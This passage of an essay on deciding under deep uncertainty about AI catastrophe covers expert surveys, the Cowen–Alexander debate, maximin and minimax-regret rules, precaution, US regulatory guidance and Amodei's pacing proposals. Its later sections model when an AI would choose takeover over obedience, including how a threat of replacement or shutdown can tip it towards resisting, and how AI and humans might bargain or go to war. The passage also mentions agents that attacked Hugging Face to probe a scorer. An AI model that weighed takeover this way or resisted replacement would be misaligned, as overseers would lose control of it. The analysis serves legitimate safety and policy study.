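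Estimates also vary greatly depending on who answers. The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and their average before the event began was 50.5 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, which includes all the earlier estimates, so their 10 per cent is more a repetition of those estimates than an independent opinion.

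The newest detailed figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and asked separately about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert answered:

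| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are not probabilities of extinction, and they exclude a takeover that kills few people. Comparing the columns is probably more informative than looking at any single entry. Experts may have no sound basis for choosing 10 per cent over 3 or 30, yet still have good reasons to think rapid progress is several times more dangerous. In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt.

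Other recent surveys are hard to compare with this one. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is so far above the institute's 1 per cent for 2030 that the two panels must have had very different outcomes in mind. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but someone can hold that opinion without having a particular probability in mind.

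The institute's panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70, and the median member of the public at 35. Forecasters have better evidence for this question, including records of cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and people will be able to check the forecasts. Panel members disagreed about what would follow such a disaster. Some expected it to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity, which would make the larger one less likely.

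## What should be done if no probability can be given?

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to build and what to forbid, whether or not anyone can give the probability of a catastrophe. People who agree that the future of AI is deeply uncertain draw opposite conclusions from that. *Against AI As An Existential Risk* (Birnbaum, 2024) lists Knightian uncertainty among the reasons to doubt the danger, and a commenter asked why it wasn't a reason to be more careful.

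### Which way does uncertainty point?

The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known case for going ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on his blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He compares AI to the printing press. Nobody who saw the first presses had any real idea of what would follow, which included the scientific revolution and, Cowen suggests, Europe's wars of religion. Yet anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. Cowen thinks the long-term effects of AI are just as hard to foresee. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments for doom, because it is easier to describe a collapse than to describe how a transformed society would hold together, so people who keep speculating will tend to become more pessimistic.

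Cowen's main argument is that the consequences of stopping AI development are also unknown. Americans have lived for decades in a world their country dominated, with little radical technological change, and Cowen thinks this period is ending whatever they do about AI. A country that stopped would still face upheaval, perhaps without gaining anything, and China might build the technology instead. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) also argues that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. He does not claim that AI is certainly safe, however, and he has funded some work on alignment.

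Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Suppose an alien starship a hundred miles long is approaching Earth. We could list a hundred possibilities, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or long dead, and only one might be that they kill us. That wouldn't make the danger 1 per cent, because nothing makes the possibilities equally likely. Past cases don't settle the risk from AI either. A hundred or so major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its human-like predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

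Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to expect safety. But his own rule for total ignorance is not much better. He says we should assign a probability of 50 per cent to any statement we know nothing about, but any such figure depends on how we divide up the possibilities. His estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction comes from thinking about AI at length, not from this rule.

He also leaves Cowen's main argument largely unanswered. If every option has unknown consequences, people who favour stopping can't treat it as the safe default. But Cowen needs more than this to justify going ahead, because some options have much worse possible outcomes than others, and a society that can't avoid change can still choose how fast to change. Cowen's agnosticism is also selective, since he predicts immense benefits and a longer period of American leadership while saying that nobody can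 foresee the harm AI will do.

*Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* makes a different objection, which is that engineers can predict that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. The case for existential risk is likewise mostly about how a machine could fail, so the unpredictability of history doesn't refute it. But reactor engineers have a well-tested theory, and nobody has one for superintelligence.

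### One decision, several rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a precise probability. Suppose a government can let companies build advanced AI now, make them add costly safeguards, or delay development. AI may turn out to be easy or hard to control. The table below uses invented numbers, where 0 stands for life as it is today and −1,000 for a permanent loss of human control. If AI is hard to control, the safeguards turn that loss into a serious disaster from which people recover.

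| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Build with safeguards | 90 | −60 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that AI is hard to control, the expected utilities are:

build now: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

build with safeguards: 90(1 − p) − 60p = 90 − 150p

delay: 0

Building now is best if p is below about 1 per cent, safeguards are best between 1 and 60 per cent, and delay is best above that. Someone whose credence is a range from 1 to 20 per cent gets two values for each option:

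| | If p is 1% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 89 | −120 |
| Build with safeguards | 88.5 | 60 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

Safeguards are better than delay at every probability in the range, so this person can reject delay without settling on one probability. Building now is very slightly better than safeguards at one end of the range and far worse at the other. A cautious person might judge each option by its lowest expected utility in the range, and would then choose safeguards.

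**Break-even analysis** finds how likely a danger must be for a precaution to be worthwhile. The safeguards lose 10 points if AI is easy to control and save 940 if it is hard, so they are worth having if p, the probability that it is hard, is above 10/950, or about 1 per cent. A decision-maker needs to judge only whether p is above that threshold.

**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −60 and 0, so the choice is delay. It would still be delay if success were worth a million points instead of 100, because maximin leaves out possible gains.

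**Minimax regret** is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse its result is than the best one available in the same circumstances.

| | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Build with safeguards | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who uses maximin will delay, someone who uses minimax regret will build with safeguards, and someone who maximises expected utility and thinks the danger is below 1 per cent will build now. They can disagree about what to do even if they agree on every number in the first table.

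Minimax regret also has the odd feature that adding an option can change the choice between the others, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose the government considers a crash programme of civil defence, worth −200 if AI is easy to control and 100 if it is hard. The programme's own largest regret is 300, so the government won't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret for safeguards to 160 and leaves the largest regret for delay at 100, so the government switches from safeguards to delay.

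### When to plan for the worst

The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice but thought it suited only special situations. Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). On Gardiner's account, governments should guard against the worst case when:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
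- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. He illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. In the first you get either $100 or a bullet, and in the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second, since an extra $50 is not worth the chance of a bullet. If you knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, the first might be better.

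Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions, because the world economy could afford to cut emissions. He thought genetically modified crops did too, though that example is less convincing today. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that his principle does not match people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases.

AI fits the first and third conditions fairly well, but the second is harder to meet. People who expect superintelligence usually expect enormous benefits if it goes well, including cures for most diseases, so they can hardly say that they care little about the gains. Someone who expects only modest benefits from AI could accept the second condition, but would probably also doubt that AI could overpower humanity.

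Advocates of delay can reply that it only postpones the benefits. The table gives delay a value of 0, as if the benefits never came. If they came late and were still worth 80, the largest regret for delay would fall from 100 to 20, and delay would replace safeguards as the minimax-regret choice. Delay would also have the highest expected utility whenever p was above about 14 per cent. People who die of a curable disease while they wait would still lose a great deal.

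The case for caution may not require unknown probabilities at all. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. One way to model such a person is to square the chance of the better outcome. Safeguards are then worth

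−60 + 150(1 − p)²

which reaches 0 when p is about 37 per cent. This person would switch from safeguards to delay at that point, while someone who maximised expected utility would wait until p reached 60 per cent. On this approach, Bayesians who insist on giving probabilities can still disagree about how much caution is reasonable.

### What caution costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, accepts that Knightian uncertainty is real and that maximin is sometimes sensible. Most of his objections are about cost. Everyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, with or without maximin, but real precautions are expensive. If a new technology could bring benefits of $2 billion a year or losses of $10 million, and nobody knew the odds, a government that followed maximin would ban it to avoid a loss it could easily afford.

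Spending money on one danger also leaves less for others. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it spends whatever it takes to prevent the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the lesser disasters that are very likely to happen.

Precautions have worst cases of their own, and *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives examples. Research on new germs might help to stop the next pandemic or might cause it, and missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or might set one off. Someone who tries to avoid every possible catastrophe can neither do the research nor ban it.

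The same applies to delaying AI. If one country's delay allowed a careless rival to build the technology first, the worst outcome of delay would be −1,000 instead of 0. Maximin would then select safeguards, whose worst outcome is −60. So one forecast about a rival's behaviour changes the choice, although maximin was supposed to work without forecasts.

Phillips-Robins adds that maximin often gives no answer. A government facing a possible pandemic can buy masks, fund vaccines or close borders, but the same worst outcome remains possible whichever it chooses. Maximin therefore does not rank these options or help the government decide how much to spend. This is a serious problem for AI policy because most proposed measures would make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

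Phillips-Robins also repeats the common objection that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. A regulator who followed it would have to reject a drug expected to save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001 per cent chance that it would harm millions. Sunstein has a good answer. He would consider maximin only where nobody knows the probability, and the regulator in this example knows it. Phillips-Robins replies with the Bayesian argument that policymakers' choices imply odds anyway, but that doesn't make the odds well founded.

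Sunstein recommends a rough comparison of costs and benefits without probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and being cautious doesn't mean giving up very large gains. When catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong precautions reasonable even though they may prove excessive.

### How plausible must the threat be?

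Anyone can invent a catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that, for all we know, God punishes people who take precautions without evidence, so precaution could be the greater danger. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is meant to exclude such cases, but Phillips-Robins objects that this requirement brings probabilities back in. We might accept a 0.01 per cent chance of an accident at a nuclear power station but refuse a 0.001 per cent chance that a new germ will escape from a laboratory, and we can't set those thresholds without numbers.

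This is largely right, but drawing a line requires less than a full estimate. In the first table, people only have to decide whether the danger is above about 1 per cent, which they can do even if they can't choose between 5 and 30 per cent. Break-even analysis still doesn't avoid the dispute over probabilities entirely. If we use the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction as rough values of p, the experts' 3 per cent is above the line and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is below it.

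The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a permanent loss of control counted as −10,000, safeguards would be worth having at a probability of about 0.1 per cent, which even the superforecasters' figure exceeds. If the stakes are high enough, any probability above zero justifies safeguards. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at at least $600 trillion. On that figure, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million. By the same reasoning, a scheme would be worth that much if someone merely claimed it would achieve this reduction.

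Phillips-Robins calls this the problem of fanaticism, and illustrates it with a fear about particle accelerators. Some scientists had raised the remote possibility that one might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that would collapse the Earth into a dense ball. One answer is that the more extravagant a claim is, the less we should believe it without good evidence. The claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but the claim that it will save billions suggests that someone has made a mistake. If the probability falls faster than the stakes rise, a bigger promised benefit makes the policy less attractive.

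To be realistic, a threat therefore needs a mechanism that survives criticism and some evidence that its parts work. Physicists could answer fears about accelerators by pointing out that cosmic rays had struck the Moon with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody can offer similar reassurance about superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis would not be enough to make the AI threat realistic, because it is only about what is possible. Evidence from real systems counts for more. The Hugging Face incident makes the early steps of the argument realistic in Gardiner's sense, but nobody has observed the later ones.

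The choice of precaution also depends on the details of the optimisation argument. The first table assumes that safeguards would limit the damage if AI proved hard to control. MIRI expects that a superintelligence would get round them, in which case −60 should be −1,000. Safeguards would then lose 10 points and achieve nothing. Maximin and minimax regret would both lead to delay, and so would expected utility if p were above about 9 per cent. If the sceptics are right that a complex world would frustrate a hostile AI, −60 is reasonable and may even be too pessimistic. People who refuse to give a probability still have to decide which of these accounts to believe.

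### What American regulators are told to do

American agencies assess major regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB suggested that an agency short of data might put off a decision while it learned more, but warned that delay also has costs. Phillips-Robins proposed adding guidance on catastrophic and existential risks. Agencies would still estimate costs and benefits in numbers, so the underlying rule would be expected utility. But whenever the result depended on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, they would also have to give a convincing argument in words.

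One reason for this second requirement is that some quantities have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Between 1871 and 2021, the biggest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, was 50.3 per cent. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the biggest rise would have been about 16 per cent.

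Fat tails can make an expected cost infinite. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 2 chance of costing $1 billion, a 1 in 4 chance of costing $2 billion, a 1 in 8 chance of costing $4 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds half a billion dollars to the expected cost, and the list never ends. Analysts can cap the loss at the value of everything humanity has, but the expected cost then depends on the cap. It is $6 billion with a cap of about $1 trillion, and $11 billion with a cap of about $1,000 trillion. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a similar problem can arise for climate change under certain assumptions.

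OMB issued a new Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it withdrew that version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the 2023 version of a related circular with the 1992 text. Agencies may now also have less reason to calculate costs and benefits, which would be a larger change. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, report that the Trump administration has directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. Circular A-4 also covers only formal rulemaking, so it does not apply to voluntary agreements between the White House and AI companies.

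Another proposal, made by Carpenter (2026) in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, is for the federal government to supply the missing figures by making insurance-style estimates of the cost of hypothetical AI disasters. These estimates would be rough, but officials could use them to calculate expected costs.

The law professor Matthew Tokson openly recommends maximin. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that governments have long acted on risks they could not measure, including pandemics and climate change. Many existing laws would have to go if governments could never restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Tokson also thinks AI risk is less mysterious than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Forecasters can study machines that already surpass people at narrow tasks, systems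 that have pursued the wrong goal, and species that died out when a more capable one arrived. They can then estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates.

Tokson argues persuasively that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. His appeal to experts is weaker. He says that most of them put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, but in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5 per cent for most wordings of the question.

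His policy doesn't follow from his rule either. As a first step, Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later that month. Companies could have kept building such models under the bill, so the worst case would have remained possible. A strict follower of maximin would have asked for much more. Tokson's real reason seems to be that modest precautions are worth taking if the danger is substantial, which is break-even reasoning.

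### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since proposed an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want to rely on aligning those models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They favour a broad set of defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them.

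They don't name a decision rule, but their approach is close to minimax regret, because resilience is useful in many futures. Suppose a resilience programme reduces the damage in the safeguards row from −60 to −20, but takes 5 points off both outcomes. That row becomes 85 and −25, and its largest regret falls from 60 to 25. The programme may recover some of those 5 points if AI is easy to control, since a hospital that can keep working through an AI cyberattack can also keep working through one by human attackers.

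Kapoor and colleagues also want better evidence about whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. Such tests don't require anyone to choose a policy now, and their results could give people time to change policy if needed. *The missing quadrant* also criticises people who resist change for its own sake, such as those who oppose self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

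Resilience is most useful against disasters that people survive. Spare power stations and better vaccines would help after an attack by a reckless AI or a terrorist using a chatbot. They would help much less against a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, because it could attack the defences too. The argument for making resilience central is therefore strongest if one already doubts that an AI could gain such an advantage.

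### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger from AI depends on how developers train their models, how well they can inspect them and whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous. He rejects the usual framing, in which building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices could make the risk very small.

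This shows a simplification in the table, which uses the same p in every row. Suppose careful development reduced p from 20 to 5 per cent. The expected utility of building with safeguards would rise from 60 to 82.5. Someone using maximin would not count this as an improvement, because the worst outcome would be unchanged. So Amodei is reasoning in terms of expected utility, though he doesn't calculate it. His conclusion depends on his belief that developers can make AI safe, which MIRI denies, and his company profits from continuing to build.

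Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Cowen also feared this as the worst result of delay. In 2023 Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation, but Amodei mentions that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps are a small start, but they suggest that a rival's behaviour isn't entirely fixed.

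He proposes legislation with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises. Companies at the frontier would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally;
- submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release;
- give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees;
- wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
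- hold back models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities.

Amodei suggests that the compulsory wait last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei considers this delay a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

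Waiting periods and outside tests also keep options open. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that safety advocates had long focused on measures such as transparency laws, which would let governments react quickly once the dangers became clearer. He now thinks such measures are not enough.

Waiting reduces the risk only if people can find a fault before the wait ends. In the Hugging Face incident, about seven weeks passed between the first signs that OpenAI noticed and the security alert that exposed the activity. A fault that took that long to recognise would be missed during Anthropic's 14-day wait, but found within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

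## Would an AI be held back by its own uncertainty?

An AI that planned to seize power would face the same unpredictable world as everyone else. It could not be sure that its plan would work, or what people would do if the plan failed. Whether this uncertainty would stop the AI depends on what it expects to happen if it obeys, and on how it makes decisions when it does not know the odds.

### A choice between obeying and taking over

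Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one 0, and continued obedience 40. An AI that maximises expected utility and gives itself a 50 per cent chance of success values the attempt at 50, so it attempts the takeover. It would obey if it put its chance below 40 per cent.

Now suppose the AI knows only that its chance of success lies between 10 and 90 per cent, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility in that range. This is a form of maximin, which some people recommend to governments. By this rule the attempt is worth 10, less than obeying, so the AI obeys.

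But obedience has its own uncertainties. If people might replace the AI with a newer model, an outcome it values at 5, the result changes:

| | Worst case if it attempts | Worst case if it obeys | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is safe | 10 | 40 | Obey |
| Obedience may lead to replacement | 10 | 5 | Attempt |

The AI is equally averse to uncertainty in both rows, so the same aversion can favour either obeying or resisting. An AI that considered only the worst outcome of each choice, however unlikely, would compare 0 with 5 and obey. Gallow's agent with random desires tends to avoid leaving things to chance, but an AI that obeys leaves its future to people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI facing replacement might act urgently even without being certain that its plan would work.

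The threat of shutdown also matters to an AI that simply maximises expected utility. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward r at every step while it runs. People shut it down with probability p at each step, and γ measures its patience. Then

value of obeying = r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of taking over = γr ÷ (1 − γ) − the cost of the takeover

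With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 1 per cent, obeying is worth about 50 and taking over 99 minus the cost. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default unless people align or constrain it well. But the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which leaves out the AI's uncertainty. If a failed attempt is worth 0 and there are no other costs, the AI needs these chances of success:

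| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of obeying | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

An AI needs to be nearly certain of success before it acts if it expects to keep running, but it has little to lose if it expects to be shut down early.

Uncertainty can even be a reason to break the rules. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

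### Agents that assume the worst

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which preferences lead to this kind of worst-case reasoning. An agent of this kind has a utility function and a set C of probability distributions, and it values an option at

the lowest expected utility of that option under any distribution in C

If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom so that it covers only mixtures with a sure thing. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, someone might equally dislike betting on red and betting on black from Ellsberg's urn B. But if they let a fair coin choose the colour, they have a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the proportion of red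 to black balls.

The axioms do not determine how wide the range of probabilities should be. If the AI in the first example put its chance of success between 45 and 90 per cent, even the cautious rule would lead it to attempt a takeover.

Some researchers in the rationalist community don't think a single probability is enough, and have built a theory of learning on worst-case reasoning. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it on LessWrong in 2020 as infra-Bayesianism, and MIRI helped fund a later paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

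*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the motivation for infra-Bayesian agents. Bayesian learning works well if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. But an agent is part of the world, along with other agents at least as complicated, so it can't hold an exact model of everything. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all wrong can become confident in one of them. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, and assumes the worst case where it doesn't.

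New information can lead an agent that judges options by their worst case to abandon a plan it had rated as better. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, and the agent must bet on a ball drawn from it. A bet on "black or yellow" has a 2 in 3 chance of winning whatever the mix, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be as low as 1 in 3, so the agent chooses "black or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and reveals only that it isn't yellow. The agent's bet now wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls at all. The other bet wins if the ball is red, which has a chance of at least 1 in 3, so the agent wants to switch to the bet it had rated as worse.

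Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by remembering, for each possible mix, what they would have won if the ball had been yellow. A mix with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, so the original bet was good under that mix, and the agent keeps it. Without a method like this, an AI that had planned to obey might change its mind after harmless news.

Aryal and colleagues built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a gambling machine with two arms, one of which gave rewards more often. In "risky" worlds, the agent occasionally lost 1,000 points when it pulled that arm.

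| Agent | Runs with a catastrophe, when 99% of worlds are risky |
|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 4% |
| Bayesian that expects 99% of worlds to be risky | 4% |
| Bayesian that expects 1% of worlds to be risky | 65% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no better than one with correct expectations. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, its caution typically left it 39.6 points short of the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 points for a Bayesian agent that expected safety.

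In this test, a catastrophe means a loss to the agent. A takeover could be catastrophic for people but carry little risk for the AI, and then worst-case reasoning about its own reward would not protect anyone.

### An agent that asks first

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can defer to a mentor, such as a human. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a fixed threshold β, such as 95 per cent, and looks for the plan with the best worst case among them. It tends to defer when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than this plan, and it always defers if every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

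Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never cause a given kind of event for the first time unless the mentor chooses the action.

The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens, and then gives zero reward for ever. No observation before the event can distinguish this model from the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, the worst case for causing the event is always zero. In the takeover example, the attempt would be worth 0 instead of 10, so the AI would obey even if replacement were worth only 5.

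The required pessimism can be extreme. If the agent initially gives the imagined model a probability w, its chance of causing the event is at most

(1 − β) ÷ w

If w is 1 in 1,000, β must be 99.999 per cent to bring this limit down to 1 per cent. An agent with a β of 95 per cent gets no guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the agent's models include the true world, an assumption infra-Bayesians want to avoid. It rules out a catastrophe altogether only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. The calculations are infeasible except for very simple sets of models, although Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will work. A very pessimistic agent might also leave curing cancer to the mentor, because a cure would be unprecedented too. The result shows that a cautious design is possible in principle, but it gives no reason to expect an AI with a different design to be cautious.

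### The optimiser's curse

An AI that compares many plans has a further reason to distrust the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because it is likely to be one that was overestimated by chance. Unlike Goodhart's law, which involves a faulty measure, the optimiser's curse requires only random error.

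Suppose every takeover plan an AI can think of has a 20 per cent chance of success, and so is worth 20. The AI's estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Obedience is still worth 40.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 |
| 100 | 45 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 20 |

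An AI that took its estimates at face value would usually obey after comparing ten plans but usually attempt a takeover after comparing a hundred, even though none of the plans was any good. The curse is weaker when one option is much better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the expected disappointment for three options as 0.85 standard deviations if their true values are equal, and 0.07 if the true values are three standard deviations apart.

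The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and to move less reliable estimates further. If the true values of plans varied about as much as the AI's errors, it should move each estimate halfway to the average. An estimate of 45 would fall to 32.5, and the AI would obey, but an estimate of 70 would fall to 45, and the AI would go ahead with the plan. A superintelligence would presumably know about the problem, since LessWrong has published a guide to it, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

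An AI that ignored the curse would attempt more takeovers than one that corrected for it, and each attempt would be more likely to fail. Those failures could be very harmful, but they might also give people the second chance that MIRI doesn't expect.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

If a takeover is a gamble, an AI and humanity might both prefer a deal. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies a model that political scientists use to explain wars. In the model, two sides want the same resources, and fighting destroys some of them. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the original total from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gave each more than 40 per cent.

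Disagreement about the odds of winning a war can prevent a deal, though uncertainty about the result alone doesn't. If both sides think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 64 per cent of the total from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between AI and humans, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind. People might also refuse to believe that a machine could beat them. In this model, an unpredictable world can therefore make war more likely. Caution on both sides would help, because if each side put its chance of winning at 30 to 70 per cent and judged war by the worst case, it would value fighting at only 24 per cent of the total.

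A deal also has to last. If AI is becoming more powerful, people may expect it to demand better terms later and may attack while they can still win. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Goldstein adds that an off switch is particularly hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in any later dispute.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. They use these illustrative payoffs for the AI, and humans face the same ones in reverse:

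| | Humans attack | Humans do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| AI does not attack | 0 | 3,000 |

The AI does better if it attacks, no matter what humans do, so its uncertainty about their intentions can't hold it back. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade, which would make peace more valuable.

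If trade raised the payoff from mutual peace to 6,000, an AI that maximised expected utility would keep the peace as long as it thought humans were more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. But an AI that had no idea what humans would do and assumed the worst would attack however profitable the trade, because its worst payoff from attacking is 1,000 and its worst from keeping the peace is 0.

Neither model covers an AI so powerful that it has little to fear from a war. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise observes that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments to one another that humans cannot. If so, an AI might find it easier to bargain with another AI than with people.

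### How language models choose

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a version of Ellsberg's urn experiment on language models. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. When the researchers steered two small models towards sadness, the preference weakened.

Ellsberg's puzzle is famous, so the models may have been partly repeating what people have written about it. Even if the preference is real, the takeover example shows that it would not reliably make an AI obey.

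Developers might do better to train AI systems to dislike risk, including risks with known odds. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, aimed for an agent whose utility from x dollars is

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

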